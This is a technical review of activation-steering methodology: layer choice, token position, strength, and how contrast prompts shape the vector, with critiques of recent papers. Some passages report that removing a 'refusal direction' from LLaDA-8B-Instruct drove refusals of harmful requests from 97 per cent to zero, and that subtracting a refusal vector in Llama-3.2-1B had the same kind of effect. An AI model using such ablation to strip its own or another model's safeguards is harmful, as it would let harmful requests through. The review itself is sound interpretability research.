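Researchers often choose a steering layer by training a probe at every layer and steering where the probe is most accurate. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, tested this on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a 28-layer model that accepts text, sound and images. At each layer they took the difference in means between joyful and neutral samples, removed two directions that dominated the whole dataset, and scaled the result to 12 per cent of the activation's length. The steered model wrote up to 80 tokens in response to each of 30 neutral prompts, and a separate emotion classifier estimated the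 probability that each text was joyful. The table gives the average change in that probability.

| Layers that received the vector | Joy vector | 95% interval | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | +0.55 | +0.39 to +0.69 | −0.10 |
| 18 | +0.15 | −0.004 to +0.31 | −0.07 |
| 27 | +0.02 | −0.08 to +0.13 | +0.02 |

Probes detected emotion best at layer 27, but steering there had the same effect as steering with a random direction. Wang and colleagues report that steering at the four earlier layers had roughly 26 times the effect of steering at layer 27.

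That figure doesn't isolate the choice of layer, because the four-layer condition used earlier layers and also made four additions instead of one. Wang and colleagues reply that which layer is used matters more than how many, since layer 18 alone had about seven times the effect of layer 27. But the interval for layer 18 includes zero. Moving from layer 27 to layer 18 also accounts for just 0.13 of the total difference of 0.53, and the remaining 0.40 appeared only with four layers.

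The ratio is also unstable because its denominator is close to zero. If the true effect at layer 27 were 0.13, the top of its interval, the ratio would be about four. A fairer test would compare four late layers with four earlier ones.

The evidence is better for the more modest claim that layer 27 is a bad place to add this vector. Wang and colleagues also steered at each of the 28 layers separately, using three emotions, 20 prompts and five random seeds. The effects were near zero at layers 0 to 5 and 25 to 27. They peaked at layer 18 for joy (+0.19), layer 17 for anger (+0.08) and layer 20 for sadness (+0.04). A replicator who used the probe to choose layer 27 would have found almost no effect, even though a usable joy vector existed at layer 18.

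Wang and colleagues go further and describe reading and steering as distinct operations carried out by different layers, but their data support only a partial separation. They decided before the experiment that either of two results would count as a separation: a correlation below 0.30 between probe accuracy and steering effect across layers, or a gap of at least five layers between the two peaks. In all three models they tested, the peaks were 7 to 10 layers apart, which met the second criterion. The correlation was 0.36 to 0.55, too high to meet the first, so probe accuracy gave some indication of where steering would work.

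A gap between two peaks is also a noisy measure, because the best reading layer can shift a lot when the prompts change slightly. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, chose the best layer for detecting unsafe requests eight times, leaving out a different group of prompts each time. Any two training sets shared six of their seven groups, yet the chosen layer ranged from 12 to 23 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 27 to 45 in Qwen2.5-14B. This is probably because the concept can be read almost equally well from many layers, so small differences determine which layer ranks first.

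### Why the two papers recommend different depths

Billa recommends steering at layers where the logit lens already ranks the correct word first, which in Gemma-2-2B were the last few. Wang and colleagues recommend layers from about half to three quarters of the way through the model. In their model, the word for the target emotion typically entered the logit lens's top 50 only at layer 23, after the best layers for steering. They suggest that by then the output word is already determined, so it is too late for the vector to change it.

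Much of the disagreement comes from what each experiment measures. Billa measures the probability of one next word, which a vector added at a late layer can raise directly. Wang and colleagues score a passage of free text. When they add a vector to a token at layer 18, attention in the remaining layers can carry the change to later tokens, so all the earlier steered tokens can influence each new word. A change at the last layer can affect later tokens only through the word the model outputs.

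The vectors also differ, because Billa groups prompts by their correct answer, while Wang and colleagues group samples by the emotion they contain. Haim and McNamee's results suggest that the answer vector should work at a later layer than the input vector. This is only an inference, since Haim and McNamee studied months, days and hours, but it fits both results.

Billa's refusal experiment also suggests this. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers, subtracting a refusal vector had a strong effect from the middle layer onwards. The middle layer was a reasonable choice for refusal, which affects the whole answer, even though it was useless for turning London into Paris.

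The two papers define readability differently. Wang and colleagues trained probes on activations from sound or images, tested them on activations from text, and chose the layer where the probes transferred best. A_lin uses no trained probe and measures only information that the output step can already turn into the right word. A concept can therefore be highly readable by Wang and colleagues' definition while its A_lin is zero.

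When Billa did use trained probes to choose the layer, the results partly agreed with Wang and colleagues'. Steering at the probe's best layer gave 1 per cent of the best available effect for sequences and 40 per cent for geography, but 87 per cent for arithmetic. Billa stresses that the probes were more than 93 per cent accurate at every layer, even where steering had no effect. That accuracy is less striking than it sounds, because if the probes separated prompts with the target answer from all others, as the description implies, always guessing "other" would have scored 88 to 98 per cent in these three families.

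### Reading at one layer and steering at another

Other experiments give no general rule for predicting the best steering layer from the best probing layer. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, studied deception, sycophancy and awareness of high stakes in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The best steering layer could be well before the best detection layer, and it depended on both the behaviour and the data. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) reports contrasting results for two speech models. For vectors representing the speaker's sex or gender in Whisper, the correlation between probe accuracy and steering benefit across layers was about zero. Probe accuracy peaked at layer 9 and steering benefit at layer 23. For age vectors in HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64, and the peaks were at layers 13 and 12. A probe can therefore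 narrow the search in some cases, but a null steering result at the layer where the probe is most accurate is weak evidence about nearby layers.

A researcher who reads at one layer and steers at another also has to decide whether to compute a new vector for the steering layer. Bajwa and Poesio compute one for each layer they steer. This choice matters, as Sinii and colleagues showed when they followed the change caused by an early vector through the model. The change became almost perpendicular to the vectors they had trained at later layers.

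A vector taken from one layer can still work when added at another. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studied whether models correct themselves after steering pushes them off course. For Llama-3.3-70B, the available sparse autoencoder came from layer 50, but steering at layer 33 produced better answers and clearer examples of self-correction. The paper acknowledges that choosing the layer for its favourable results could introduce bias. Someone repeating the experiment needs to know both layers, because if they knew only that the autoencoder came from layer 50, they might add the vector there, 17 layers too late.

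## Where in the text and how strongly the vector is added

Two researchers can add the same vector at the same layer and still run very different experiments, because they also have to choose which tokens receive it and how large to make it. These two choices interact. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, added difference-in-means vectors to four different sets of tokens. For each set they looked for the smallest strength at which most outputs began to turn into nonsense:

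| Tokens that received the vector | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| All generated tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| All prompt and generated tokens | 3 | 3 |

A strength of 10 is well within the limit when steering only the last prompt token, but twice the limit when steering the whole prompt. So someone who copies the strength from a paper but steers more tokens may get gibberish, and someone who steers fewer may get no effect. The number of tokens doesn't fully explain the differences in the table, since the models wrote up to 32 tokens and steering all of them was no more disruptive than steering one.

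### Prompt tokens and generated tokens

A left-to-right model predicts the first word of its answer from the last prompt token, so a vector added only to generated tokens can't change that word. This matters for refusal, which often depends on whether the answer opens with "Sorry". Adding the vector to the last prompt token can change the first word, and later tokens can also attend to the altered activation.

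The term "last-token steering" could describe any of three procedures. Most software stores its results for earlier tokens, so after the first pass through the prompt, each pass processes only one new token. Code that adds the vector at the last position of every pass then steers the last prompt token and every generated token. With storage switched off, the same code steers only the current last token, because each pass recomputes all the earlier ones without the vector. The third procedure adds the vector only once, at the last prompt token.

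Steering every token is often unnecessary. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) decided at random whether to add the vector at each token. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering half of the tokens kept over 95 per cent of the reduction in toxic language achieved by steering all of them. Steering emotions required a larger share of tokens, and steering 70 per cent of them kept over three quarters of the effect. In the toxicity test on Gemma 2 2B, the text became more repetitive and less fluent as the share of steered tokens rose.

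Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, steered only one or five tokens, starting with the last prompt token. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the effect of steering the whole answer, with less loss of accuracy on general tests. In one example, the steered model opened with "Sorry" and went on refusing without further steering. Brief steering could also change how a model formatted its final answer after reasoning. The effect may persist because the model's first words become part of its context, or because some internal state outlasts the intervention. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

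Steering fewer tokens usually calls for a larger strength. Eshraghi and colleagues found that the best strength tended to rise as the share of steered tokens fell, and Zhu and Zhu derive an approximate exchange rate. Suppose an experiment adds a vector at strength λ to a set of tokens S, and a later token attends to each token i in S with weight aᵢ. To have a similar effect on the attention output by steering only token j, the strength should be

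β = λ × (sum of aᵢ over all tokens in S) / aⱼ

If S has four tokens with an attention weight of 0.1 each, steering only one of them takes four times the strength to match steering all four. If the chosen token has a weight of only 0.02 out of a total of 0.4, it takes 20 times the strength. Of the strengths tested in OLMo 3 7B, the one given by this formula came closest to matching the attention output from steering 128 tokens. The formula assumes that the vector leaves the attention weights unchanged, and Zhu and Zhu warn that the matching strength isn't necessarily the best one for changing behaviour.

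Which tokens matter also depends on the kind of model. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* tested models that start from an answer made entirely of blanks and fill it in over many steps. Instead of adding a vector, the experiment removed the refusal direction v, scaled to length 1, from every activation:

h ← h − (h · v)v

In LLaDA-8B-Instruct, removing the refusal direction at every layer, token and step reduced the share of harmful requests answered with a stock refusal phrase from 97 per cent to zero. Removing it only from prompt tokens kept most of the effect, but removing it only from response tokens did little or nothing. Someone who had tried only the response tokens would have concluded that the direction was irrelevant to refusal. The first few filling-in steps accounted for most of the effect. Steering generated tokens can have a stronger effect in left-to-right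 models, where Gao and colleagues' vectors were strong enough to ruin the text when added to those tokens.

### What a strength of 1 means

The steering strength α is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the vector it multiplies. If a difference-in-means vector has length 8, then α = 1 adds a vector of length 8. Many researchers first rescale the vector to length 1, in which case the same α adds a vector an eighth as long.

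The effect of a vector also depends on the length of the activation it is added to. A vector of length 8 is 20 per cent of an activation of length 40, but only 4 per cent of one of length 200. To keep the same proportion, the replicator would have to raise α from 1 to 5. Activations usually get longer from layer to layer and differ in length between models, so a strength that works in one layer or model may be far too small in another. Some researchers avoid this problem by setting the strength as a percentage of the activation's length.

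Giving the added vector's length as a percentage of the activation's length can mislead, because much of the activation's length may come from features that all prompts share. Another option is to compare the added vector with the difference between the mean activations of the two sets of contrast prompts. If that difference has length 8, adding it shifts an activation by the full distance between the means, even when 8 is a small percentage of the activation's length. It helps to report both comparisons.

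Steering at several layers also multiplies the strength. Adding a vector of length 8 at each of four layers adds a total of 32 by the last one, if the layers in between leave it intact. This is one reason why comparing four steered layers with one can't isolate the effect of layer choice. When a direction is removed at only one layer, later layers may write it back into the residual stream. That may be why removing the refusal direction from LLaDA only at layer 23, the layer it came from, had a partial effect, while removing it at layers 9 to 24 had most of the full effect.

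The usual methods either steer a single token or use the same strength at every token they steer, according to *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), which proposes a separate strength for each token. In one alternative from *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the change depends on how far each activation already lies along the direction, ρ. Activations above a boundary m stay as they are, and the others move by 2α(m − ρ). With m = 5 and α = 1, an activation at 1 moves to 9, one at 4 moves to 6, and one at 6 doesn't move. A replicator who replaced this rule with ordinary addition would move all three by the same amount.

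### Why too little does nothing and too much yields nonsense

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed a simplified model in which only the output step follows the steered activation. The probability of each token z is then proportional to

exp(s_z + αg_z)

where s_z is the token's score without steering and g_z is how much the score gains per unit of strength. A token's probability rises as long as its g_z is higher than the average g_z of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. But as α grows, probability shifts to the tokens with the highest gains, and this raises the average. Eventually the average overtakes nearly every token, and only those with the very highest gain keep rising.

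In an invented example with three tokens, the normal first word has a score of 4 and gains nothing from the vector, "Sorry" has a score of 1 and gains 2 per unit of strength, and an unrelated token has a score of −5 and gains 3 per unit.

| Strength | Normal first word | "Sorry" | Unrelated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 4.5% | 91% | 4.5% |
| 8 | under 0.1% | 12% | 88% |

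At strength 1, the vector makes "Sorry" more than five times as likely, but a model that always picks the most probable token still writes the normal word. An experimenter who looked only at the text would see no effect. At strength 3, the vector works as intended. At strength 8, the unrelated token becomes the most probable, and the model may write it repeatedly because the vector raises its probability at every step.

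Layers in real models rescale each activation to a standard length before using it, so adding a very large vector shrinks the original content and can also produce nonsense. If an activation of length 40 receives a vector of length 8 at right angles to it, the sum has length 40.8, and after rescaling the original content keeps 98 per cent of its usual size. If the vector has length 400, the original content keeps only 10 per cent, and the later layers receive almost the same input whatever the prompt was.

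Gao and colleagues also found that, as steering strength increased in Gemma-2B-IT and Llama2-7B-Chat, the share of outputs that expressed the target concept rose to a peak and then fell, while the share of corrupted outputs kept rising. A replication that tests only one strength can therefore miss the effect if that strength is too far below or above the peak. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' analysis also predicts that the peak comes at different strengths for different prompts in a test set.

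### Replacing one activation out of many

Sometimes adding the vector at the chosen token fails at any strength, because the model can get the same information from other tokens. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct prompts with five worked examples of a task, such as writing a word in capitals or writing it twice, followed by a new word. They averaged activations from ten prompts for one task and substituted the average for the activation at the same position in a prompt for another task. If this transferred the task, an average from the capitals task would make the model write the new word in capitals, even after examples of doubled words.

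Cheng and Zhang replaced the activation at the last token of the examples, and separately at the first token of the new question. Neither transplant transferred the task at any of the 28 layers. Yet from layer 4 onwards, a simple classifier could identify the task from the activation at the last example token with 100 per cent accuracy.

Replacing the layer 8 activations at all the example tokens transferred the capitals task in 96 per cent of 50 trials. Replacing only the answers in the examples did almost as well, at 94 per cent, while replacing only the inputs never worked. Cheng and Zhang then replaced random subsets of the answer tokens, using three pairs of tasks that transferred well. Replacing seven tokens transferred the task 1 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for ten tokens, just over half of the total, and 90 per cent for all of them, about 19.

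The controls show that the content of the transplant mattered. In 20 further trials with the same two tasks, the correct activations transferred the capitals task 95 per cent of the time, while activations from a random source and noise of matching size never did. The correct activations still worked 55 per cent of the time when their positions were shuffled, so the effect depended only partly on their exact order.

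A plausible explanation for the single-token failures is that several tokens carry the same information, so changing one may have no effect even though the model uses that information. When Cheng and Zhang set the activation at the last example token to zero at layer 14, the model still did the original task perfectly, presumably because it could rely on the other examples.

The 96 per cent figure comes from a favourable pair of tasks. Across all 56 pairs the average was 16.7 per cent, and only seven pairs reached 50 per cent. Transplanting a sentiment task into a prompt about antonyms worked 6 per cent of the time, even with all the example answers replaced. Someone who chose that pair would have seen almost no effect with either method.

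The paper's title is also broader than its evidence. Cheng and Zhang's list of single positions leaves out the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts its answer. Other researchers have changed a model's answers on similar tasks by adding a vector at that token alone.

### What a failed local patch rules out

One such experiment is in Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They gave Qwen2.5-7B ten examples of turning present-tense verbs into the past tense, and Llama-3.1-8B ten examples of translating English into Spanish. They also made a second version of each prompt that hid the task by shuffling the answers among the examples. They then tried to make the model answer the shuffled prompt correctly by changing only the activation at the prompt's last token.

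As a reference, they patched that activation at the chosen layer and every later one, replacing it with the activation from the correct prompt. The model then preferred the correct answer on all 64 test prompts. This is almost guaranteed, because the last replacement gives the output step the activation from the correct prompt. It is still useful for comparison with the other interventions, which changed the activation only once, at layer 7 in Qwen and layer 8 in Llama. The table gives their effects as a percentage of the reference.

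| Change at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Activation from the correct prompt | 1.4 | −1.5 |
| Steering vector at its chosen strength | 54 | 82 |
| Same vector, shortened to the natural difference | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Random direction, as long as the steering vector | 17.5 | −32 |

The model's own activation from the correct prompt had almost no effect, but the steering vector had a large one. The vector was 77 times as long as the typical difference between the correct and shuffled activations in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. When Shih and colleagues shortened it to the length of that difference, it stopped working.

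The vector therefore didn't work by recreating the model's normal activation at that token and layer. In Qwen, the effect wasn't specific to the task, since a vector made for a different task and scaled to the same length reached 67 per cent of the reference. In Llama, no other direction exceeded 9 per cent.

The models may still represent the task internally. Shih and colleagues point out that the patch tested only one site, and that the relevant state could lie elsewhere, be spread over several activations or form in later layers. Their method suggests that it forms later, since they built the steering vectors from the outputs of attention heads at layer 13 in Llama and layers 16 to 18 in Qwen, well after the patch at layer 7 or 8. When the patch was applied, the last token may not yet have picked up information about the task from the examples. If so, the later layers would have picked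 it up from the shuffled examples regardless of the patch.

Changing the activation at one site can work when the model uses the information stored there. Shih and colleagues also trained a model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the resulting state after each one. They edited part of the layer 12 activation at a single written state, without changing the visible text. The model's next step followed the edited state 80 per cent of the time in one version of the task and 91 per cent in another, compared with about 2 per cent for random edits of the same kind.

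A null result at one site therefore shows only that this change, at this layer, token and size, wasn't enough to alter the answer. Testing every layer at the same token extends the conclusion to that token, but not to changes at many tokens at once, as Cheng and Zhang's results show.

### A readable direction that did not steer

*Representation Without Control* reports a null result of this kind for the realisation effect, the finding that people take different risks after a loss that exists only on paper than after one they have settled. Its vector is the difference in means between settled and unsettled outcomes at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B, computed from 756 pairs of prompts. The settled version scored higher along this direction in 91 per cent of new pairs of the same kind, and in 81 per cent of pairs from the steering test.

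In the steering test, the model chose a bet between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5. The experimenters rescaled the vector to length 1 and added it at the final token, at strengths of −50, 50, 75, 100 and 150. The median change in both answers was zero at every strength. The average bet rose by 7 to 15 francs, even at −50, where the vector should have had the opposite effect.

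The paper argues that the strengths weren't too small, because in that case the negative strength should at least have reversed the direction of the change. This argument is weak because a vector that is too small to change the answers in one direction will usually be too small to change them in the other.

The natural difference between settled and paper outcomes is a better guide to strength. It averaged 137 along the direction on the steering-test prompts. If that figure also assumes a vector of length 1, the positive strengths were only about 0.4 to 1.1 times the natural difference. Shih and colleagues' vectors had almost no effect in that range and worked only when they were many times larger.

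A larger strength would be a fair way to test whether the vector can change the model's bets. But success at 50 times the natural difference would be little evidence that the model uses this direction when it bets, because a vector that large may work in some other way.

The direction may have had some influence at this site. When the experimenters asked the model to label each scenario as "realised" or "paper", the share of "realised" answers rose from 14.0 to 19.8 per cent at strength 100 and fell to 12.0 per cent at −100. They treat this result only as a diagnostic because some prompts contained the instruction twice and the vector came from a larger set of prompts.

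The paper says that it didn't test other layers, other positions or several layers at once, and that readers should take its null result as "specific to this configuration". It proposes future tests that sweep over layers 14 to 22, steer at all token positions, and steer several layers together. Each of these would need its own range of strengths, because a strength of 150 that had no effect when the vector was added at one token could be far too high when it is added at every token.

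## How contrast prompts and the extraction formula shape the vector

A difference in means includes every systematic difference between the two sets of contrast prompts. Two researchers who study the same concept at the same layer and token position of the same model can therefore get different vectors if they use different prompts. The formula that turns the activations into a vector can also change the result.

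### What the prompts put into the vector

Different versions of a paper by Venkatesh and Kurapath use different prompts for the same trait. In one version, a pair of formality prompts asks for a formal and a casual message about technology trends. In another, the formal prompt asks for a professional email summarising quarterly performance, and the casual one asks the model to text a friend about how the quarter went. The two prompts in this second pair also differ in medium and audience, so the vector may partly represent those differences. Similarly, the truthfulness pair contrasts a request for an accurate summary of an event with a request for made-up details, so its vector may represent being asked to invent something.

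Prompt length can have the same effect. Suppose the first number in an activation tracks formality and the second tracks prompt length. If the formal prompts are also longer, the difference in means might be (1, 2). Someone replicating the result with prompts of equal length would get (1, 0). Both vectors add the same amount of formality, but their cosine similarity is only 0.45, where 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 opposite directions.

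Collecting more prompts of the same kind doesn't help, because the difference in length is in all of them. Joshi and colleagues use sentiment and topic to make the general point that if two features always change together in the data, no analysis of that data can separate them. Separating them requires prompts in which one changes without the other.

Multiple-choice prompts avoid many of these confounds. In the standard version, which Braun used, both prompts in a pair contain the same question and differ only in the answer letter at the end. For example, one question offers a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars in a week. The prompt ending with the letter for "now" is the positive example of short-sightedness, and the prompt ending with the other letter is the negative one. This keeps topic, wording and length the same but makes the letter itself a confound.

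Let t be the trait's contribution to the difference between the two activations, and let L be the difference between an "A" and a "B". A pair contributes t + L if A is the answer that shows the trait, and t − L if B is. If A shows the trait in a share p of the pairs, the difference in means is

v = t + (2p − 1)L

The letter cancels out when p = 0.5, which is why Tan and colleagues shuffled the option labels. When p = 0.6, the vector is t + 0.2L. If L is ten times as long as t, the letter's part of the vector is twice as long as the trait's part, even though the labels look nearly balanced.

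### Principal components and their sign

Some researchers use the first principal component, the direction along which a set of activations varies most, instead of the difference in means. This calculation does not distinguish positive prompts from negative ones.

Difference in means and PCA can give completely different vectors. Suppose the concept moves the first number in the activation up or down by 1, topic moves the second up or down by 5, and both sets of prompts contain the same mix of topics. The difference in means is (2, 0), because topic cancels out. Across all the prompts, the variance is 1 along the first number and 25 along the second, so the first principal component is (0, 1), which reflects only topic.

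Taking the principal component of the differences within matched pairs removes the topic, but standard software subtracts the average difference before finding the direction of greatest variation. That average is the difference in means, so the resulting component reflects only how individual pairs deviate from it. A researcher can avoid this by skipping the subtraction, or by flipping the sign of a random half of the differences so that their average is close to zero. "PCA on contrast pairs" is therefore an incomplete description of a method, because it omits how the average was handled.

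The sign of a principal component is arbitrary. If activations vary most along u, they vary just as much along −u, and the software may return either. The analyst has to choose the sign, usually by checking whether the positive prompts score higher along u on average than the negative ones, and flipping u if they don't. A replicator who omits this step may add a vector that points away from the concept and report that steering works backwards.

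A third formula, linear discriminant analysis, starts from the difference in means and gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot within each set. Suppose the difference in means is (2, 2) and the variance within each set is 1 in the first coordinate and 25 in the second. Dividing each coordinate by its variance gives (2, 0.08), which is 43 degrees away from the difference in means. The new direction separates the two sets better, but adding it to the average negative activation doesn't give the average positive activation, as adding the difference in means does.

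### Seven kinds of prompt for the same trait

In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested how much the prompts matter, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 multiple-choice datasets. Each dataset covered a different trait, such as willingness to accept changes to one's goals. They created seven prompt types by using one, two or all three of these elements: an appended answer letter, an instruction to show or avoid the trait, and five worked examples that did or didn't show it.

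Each vector was a difference in means at layer 13, computed from 250 examples for each type and dataset. The activations came from the answer token if the prompt had an appended answer, and otherwise from the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to choose. Every vector was then tested on 500 new questions in one fixed format.

Vectors for the same trait had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, depending on which two prompt types produced them. The most similar vectors came from the three prompt types that included an appended answer along with an instruction, examples or both. Vectors from prompt types without an appended answer had similarities of only 0.32 to 0.44 with one another. Braun and colleagues suggest that vectors from prompts with and without an appended answer differ partly because choosing a letter and continuing after one require different computations.

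Despite these differences, all seven prompt types moved the model towards the trait on average, and none was clearly the best. Braun found that the effects of many pairs of types had correlations above 0.8 across the 36 datasets, so a trait that was hard to steer with one type was usually hard to steer with the other. The correlations across individual questions were much more mixed, and the vector from worked examples alone was often negatively correlated with the others. Two vectors with the same average effect can therefore succeed on different questions.

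The comparison isn't entirely fair to all seven prompt types. The test questions resembled the prompts with only an appended answer, and Braun acknowledges that this may have favoured that type. The experiment also used layer 13, which Tan and colleagues had chosen with prompts of the same type. Finally, it added each vector at its natural length, so a direction that was less effective per unit of length could have matched a more effective one by being longer.

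### Two predictors of reliable steering

Because the trait mattered more than the prompt type, Braun and colleagues looked for properties of the activations that separate steerable traits from unsteerable ones. They found two, and a researcher can compute both from the contrast prompts before steering.

**Directional agreement** is the average cosine similarity between the vector and the activation differences of the individual pairs. The vector represents the pairs well when their differences point in similar directions, but differences that point in many directions largely cancel out and leave a short vector. Braun measured this cancellation by dividing the typical length of a pair's difference by the length of the final vector. The ratio, which would be 1 if all pairs agreed perfectly, was about 2 for the most steerable datasets and more than 4 for the least steerable.

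These ratios show that the pairs agree only loosely, even in the best cases. When all the differences are about equally long, the average cosine similarity between a pair's difference and the vector is 1 divided by the ratio. A ratio of 2 gives a similarity of 0.5, or a typical angle of 60 degrees, and a ratio of 4 gives 0.25, or about 76 degrees.

**Separability** measures how well the vector tells positive activations from negative ones. It uses each activation's position along the vector:

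d′ = |positive mean − negative mean| / √(½ × (positive variance + negative variance))

If the means are 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4 and the two sets barely overlap. If both standard deviations are 2, d′ is 1. With bell-shaped distributions, a random positive activation would then score above a random negative one only 76 per cent of the time.

Both measures correlated significantly with the size and reliability of the steering effect across the 36 datasets. For the six most steerable datasets, the average effect was between 2.12 and 3.15 depending on the prompt type, enough to multiply the odds of the trait's answer by 8 to 23. For the six least steerable, steering lowered the odds of the trait's answer on about half of the questions, and the average effect was negative for some prompt types.

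Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the trait. That is plausible, but the letter confound could produce the same pattern. Suppose every pair contains exactly the same trait component t, and A and B show the trait equally often. Half of the differences are then t + L and half are t − L. If L is at right angles to t and 3.9 times as long, the ratio is 4, even though the model represents the trait by the same direction in every pair. Low agreement may mean only that the trait's signal is small compared with something else that varies between pairs.

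High agreement can be misleading too. Prompts with instructions gave much more consistent differences than prompts with only an appended answer. With instructions alone, ten pairs were enough in most datasets to get a vector with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the one from the full data, but these vectors didn't steer better. Every positive prompt opens with one instruction and every negative prompt with another, so all the pairs share whatever distinguishes the two instructions, including irrelevant wording. Directional agreement seems to predict which traits can be steered with a given kind of prompt, but it is a poor way to choose between kinds of prompt.

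Braun also used linear discriminant analysis to find a direction that completely separated the positive and negative activations for a hard-to-steer trait. Along a linear probe's direction, the two sets overlapped only slightly. This is weak evidence that the model represents the trait linearly, because each analysis used 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each. When each example has more numbers than there are examples, a linear classifier can almost always separate its training examples, even if their labels are random. A test on new activations would be more informative.

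### Why different vectors can have the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath offer a mathematical reason why vectors as different as those from the seven prompt types might steer equally well. For a small steering strength α, the change in the model's output scores is approximately

change in scores ≈ αJv

where J, the Jacobian, is a matrix that records how much each output score changes when each number in the activation changes slightly. Suppose there is a vector v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0. Then

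J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

so v and v + v₀ have the same first-order effect. The set of all such v₀ is the null space of J. If it contains anything besides zero, infinitely many vectors pointing in different directions have the same effect, and no measurement of that effect can identify one of them as the real one.

For example, suppose the output depends only on the sum of the two numbers in an activation. Adding (2, 0) or (0, 2) raises the sum by 2, although the vectors are at right angles. Their difference, (−2, 2), is in the null space, so adding it doesn't change the output. Adding (−3, 5) also raises the sum by 2, even though its cosine similarity with (2, 0) is −0.51.

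Venkatesh and Kurapath compared a difference-in-means vector with a first principal component and found a cosine similarity of −0.54 but similar measured effects on the model's behaviour. This is possible in principle because vectors with this similarity are 123 degrees apart, so both can push towards a direction between them. But at least one must then be 61 degrees or more from that direction, so that vector would steer inefficiently.

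The sign makes the result harder to interpret. Venkatesh and Kurapath don't state a rule for choosing the sign of the principal component. With the opposite sign, the similarity would be +0.54 and the two vectors would be 57 degrees apart, which is unremarkable for two formulas. If they steered with the sign that gives −0.54, the principal component pushed activations backwards along the difference in means. It would then be surprising for the two vectors to have similar effects, unless the rest of the component compensated or neither vector had much effect.

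### Whether the experiments show a null space

A test of the null-space argument has to change the vector substantially and show that its effect stays the same. In their main test, Venkatesh and Kurapath added a random vector of length 1 at right angles to v and compared the result with v alone. They don't report the length of v, which determines how demanding the test is. The addition turns v by 45 degrees if v has length 1, but by less than 6 degrees if v has length 10. Almost any theory would predict the same behaviour after such a small turn.

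An earlier version of the paper instead chose the random vector's length so that the combined vector was about as long as v. Adding a vector at right angles to v always increases the length, so the random vector had to be small. For example, if the combined vector is at most 5 per cent longer than v, it points at most 18 degrees away from v.

The original vector also needs to have had an effect. In the earlier version, Venkatesh and Kurapath used word lists and other simple rules to score the steered text for formality, politeness and humour. Text steered with the random vector alone scored between 96 and 102 per cent as high as text steered with v. A random direction is the standard control for a steering vector, and matching it usually means that the vector did nothing specific. Venkatesh and Kurapath instead interpret the match as evidence that the two vectors are equivalent. They also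 mention that some scores were close to the top of the scale. If the unsteered model already scored that high, no vector could have raised the score much, but the table of results doesn't include the unsteered score.

Another result counts against the null-space explanation more directly. In Qwen2.5-3B, a random vector of the same length as v and at right angles to it changed the output scores nearly as much as v did. A vector in the null space would hardly have changed them. Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest that the random vector's changes are scattered across the vocabulary and don't consistently favour the trait. That would reasonably explain why a formality score might stay the same, but it differs from the null-space explanation because the model's outputs do change, in ways the score doesn't measure.

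Venkatesh and Kurapath also assume more about the null space than they show. J has a row for each vocabulary token and a column for each number in the activation. Vocabularies are much larger than activations, so J's shape doesn't guarantee a null space. They estimate its size from how activations vary across 200 prompts, which gives 139 directions that matter out of 2,048 in Qwen and 57 out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B.

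With 200 prompts, this method can find at most 200 directions, so it would assign at least 90 per cent of Qwen's directions and 95 per cent of Llama's to the null space, regardless of their effect on later layers. More fundamentally, the method measures how activations normally vary, while J measures how later layers would respond if the activations changed. A model might respond strongly to a direction along which its activations hardly ever vary. The paper acknowledges that it didn't check the estimate against the Jacobian.

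*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* reports a small number of influential directions, which is better evidence that something close to a null space exists. But those directions varied with the context. J is different for every prompt, so v and v + v₀ are interchangeable in general only if v₀ is in the null space for all prompts. Venkatesh and Kurapath's argument that more data can't resolve the ambiguity assumes that different prompts share a null space.

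Finally, the argument covers only small changes. With larger ones, v₀ can have an effect, and a long v₀ also shrinks the rest of the activation when the next layer rescales it. Many successful steering vectors are far longer than the natural difference between prompts, so the approximation may be poor for them. Venkatesh and Kurapath leave the exact nonlinear case to future work.

These objections don't affect the weaker conclusion that a successful steering experiment doesn't identify a unique vector. Joshi and colleagues call the explanations that fit the available evidence an equivalence class, and compare the situation to having two iron filings, only one of them magnetised. You can't distinguish the filings by looking at them or weighing them, but you can with a magnet. Likewise, two vectors may be equivalent under one test and clearly different under another, as Zhao and colleagues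 found with their harmfulness and refusal directions.

### What a low cosine similarity shows

A low cosine similarity between an original vector and a replicated one isn't evidence that the original result was false. The two may contain the same amount of the concept but different confounds, or they may point in different directions but affect the same later computation. The comparison is also meaningless unless both vectors come from the same layer of the same model.

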